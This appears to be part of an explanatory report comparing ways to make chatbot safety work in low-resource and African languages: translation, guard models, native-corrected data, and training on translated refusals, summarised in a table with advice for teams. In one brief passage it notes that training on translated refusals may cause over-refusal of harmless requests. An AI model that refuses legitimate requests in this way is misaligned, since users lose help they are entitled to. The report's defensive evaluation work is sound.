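Translated data can also help. A study of Hindi that Lemofouet and colleagues cite found that 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The few-example classifier by Aziz and colleagues learned from machine-translated requests and recognized most of the harmful requests in IndoSafety.

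One compromise is to have native speakers correct machine-made text. For *AfriGuard*, a language model invented situations in each country and wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each situation. A program translated the requests, and native speakers corrected the translations and labeled them. Because each situation has both harmless and harmful requests, a model can't score well by flagging every mention of a sensitive subject.

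This produced about 960 training requests per language. Training on such data raised the weighted F1 score of Tiny Aya Earth, a small general model, from 75.5 to 86.8 in distinguishing safe from unsafe requests in African languages. The model also gave more proper refusals and fewer garbled answers. A guard model with 270 million parameters, trained on a larger version of the data, performed about as well as some models 30 times its size. But AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, trained on the same data, improved mainly in English.

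### Which remedy suits which team?

Teams that can choose their chatbot should first compare models in the languages they serve, because the differences between models can be larger than the effect of any of these remedies. In *AfriGuard*, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 for safety in African languages and 98.8 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. The judge was another OpenAI model and may have favored Luna, but this bias is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

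| Remedy | Data needed per language | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then check in English | None, but translation must work well | Beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages | Misses harm that translation hides |
| Guard or general model that reads the original | None to start | General models had F1 scores of 65 to 81 in ten African languages | Guards with fixed categories did no better than flagging everything |
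| MPO | 100 machine-translated requests with two answers each | Failures to refuse in Bengali fell from 49.5% to 12.4% for Llama | Needs access to the model's parameters and good safety in English |
| English requests with translated refusals | One instruction and one refusal | Blocked over 99% of MultiJail | Lost about 5% of exam performance, and may cause over-refusal |
| Detector that ignores language | About 300 checked translations, or none if it generalizes | Average F1 score of 97 in languages left out of training | Only 60 test prompts per language |
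| Native-written or native-corrected data | About 1,000 requests and several annotators | Tiny Aya Earth improved from 75.5 to 86.8 in African languages | Cost, and little evidence for other languages |

A team with no data in a language should start by translating requests into English and having a strong general model check them against rules written in English. If the team can also retrain its chatbot, training on English requests paired with translated refusals takes the fewest extra resources, but the team should also test whether the chatbot then refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

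A team with a few dozen examples, half of them harmless, can compare guard models and choose between strict and loose settings. If it runs an open model, it can also calibrate a classifier like the one by Aziz and colleagues, which used 64 examples. It should hold some examples back from calibration for a final test, although so few can reveal only large problems.

A team with native annotators should have them write pairs of harmful and harmless requests, in dialect and mixed language as well as the standard form. The annotators can also correct translations to add training data, but the test set should consist of requests they wrote themselves, because a translated test set would mainly show how well the system handles translated English.
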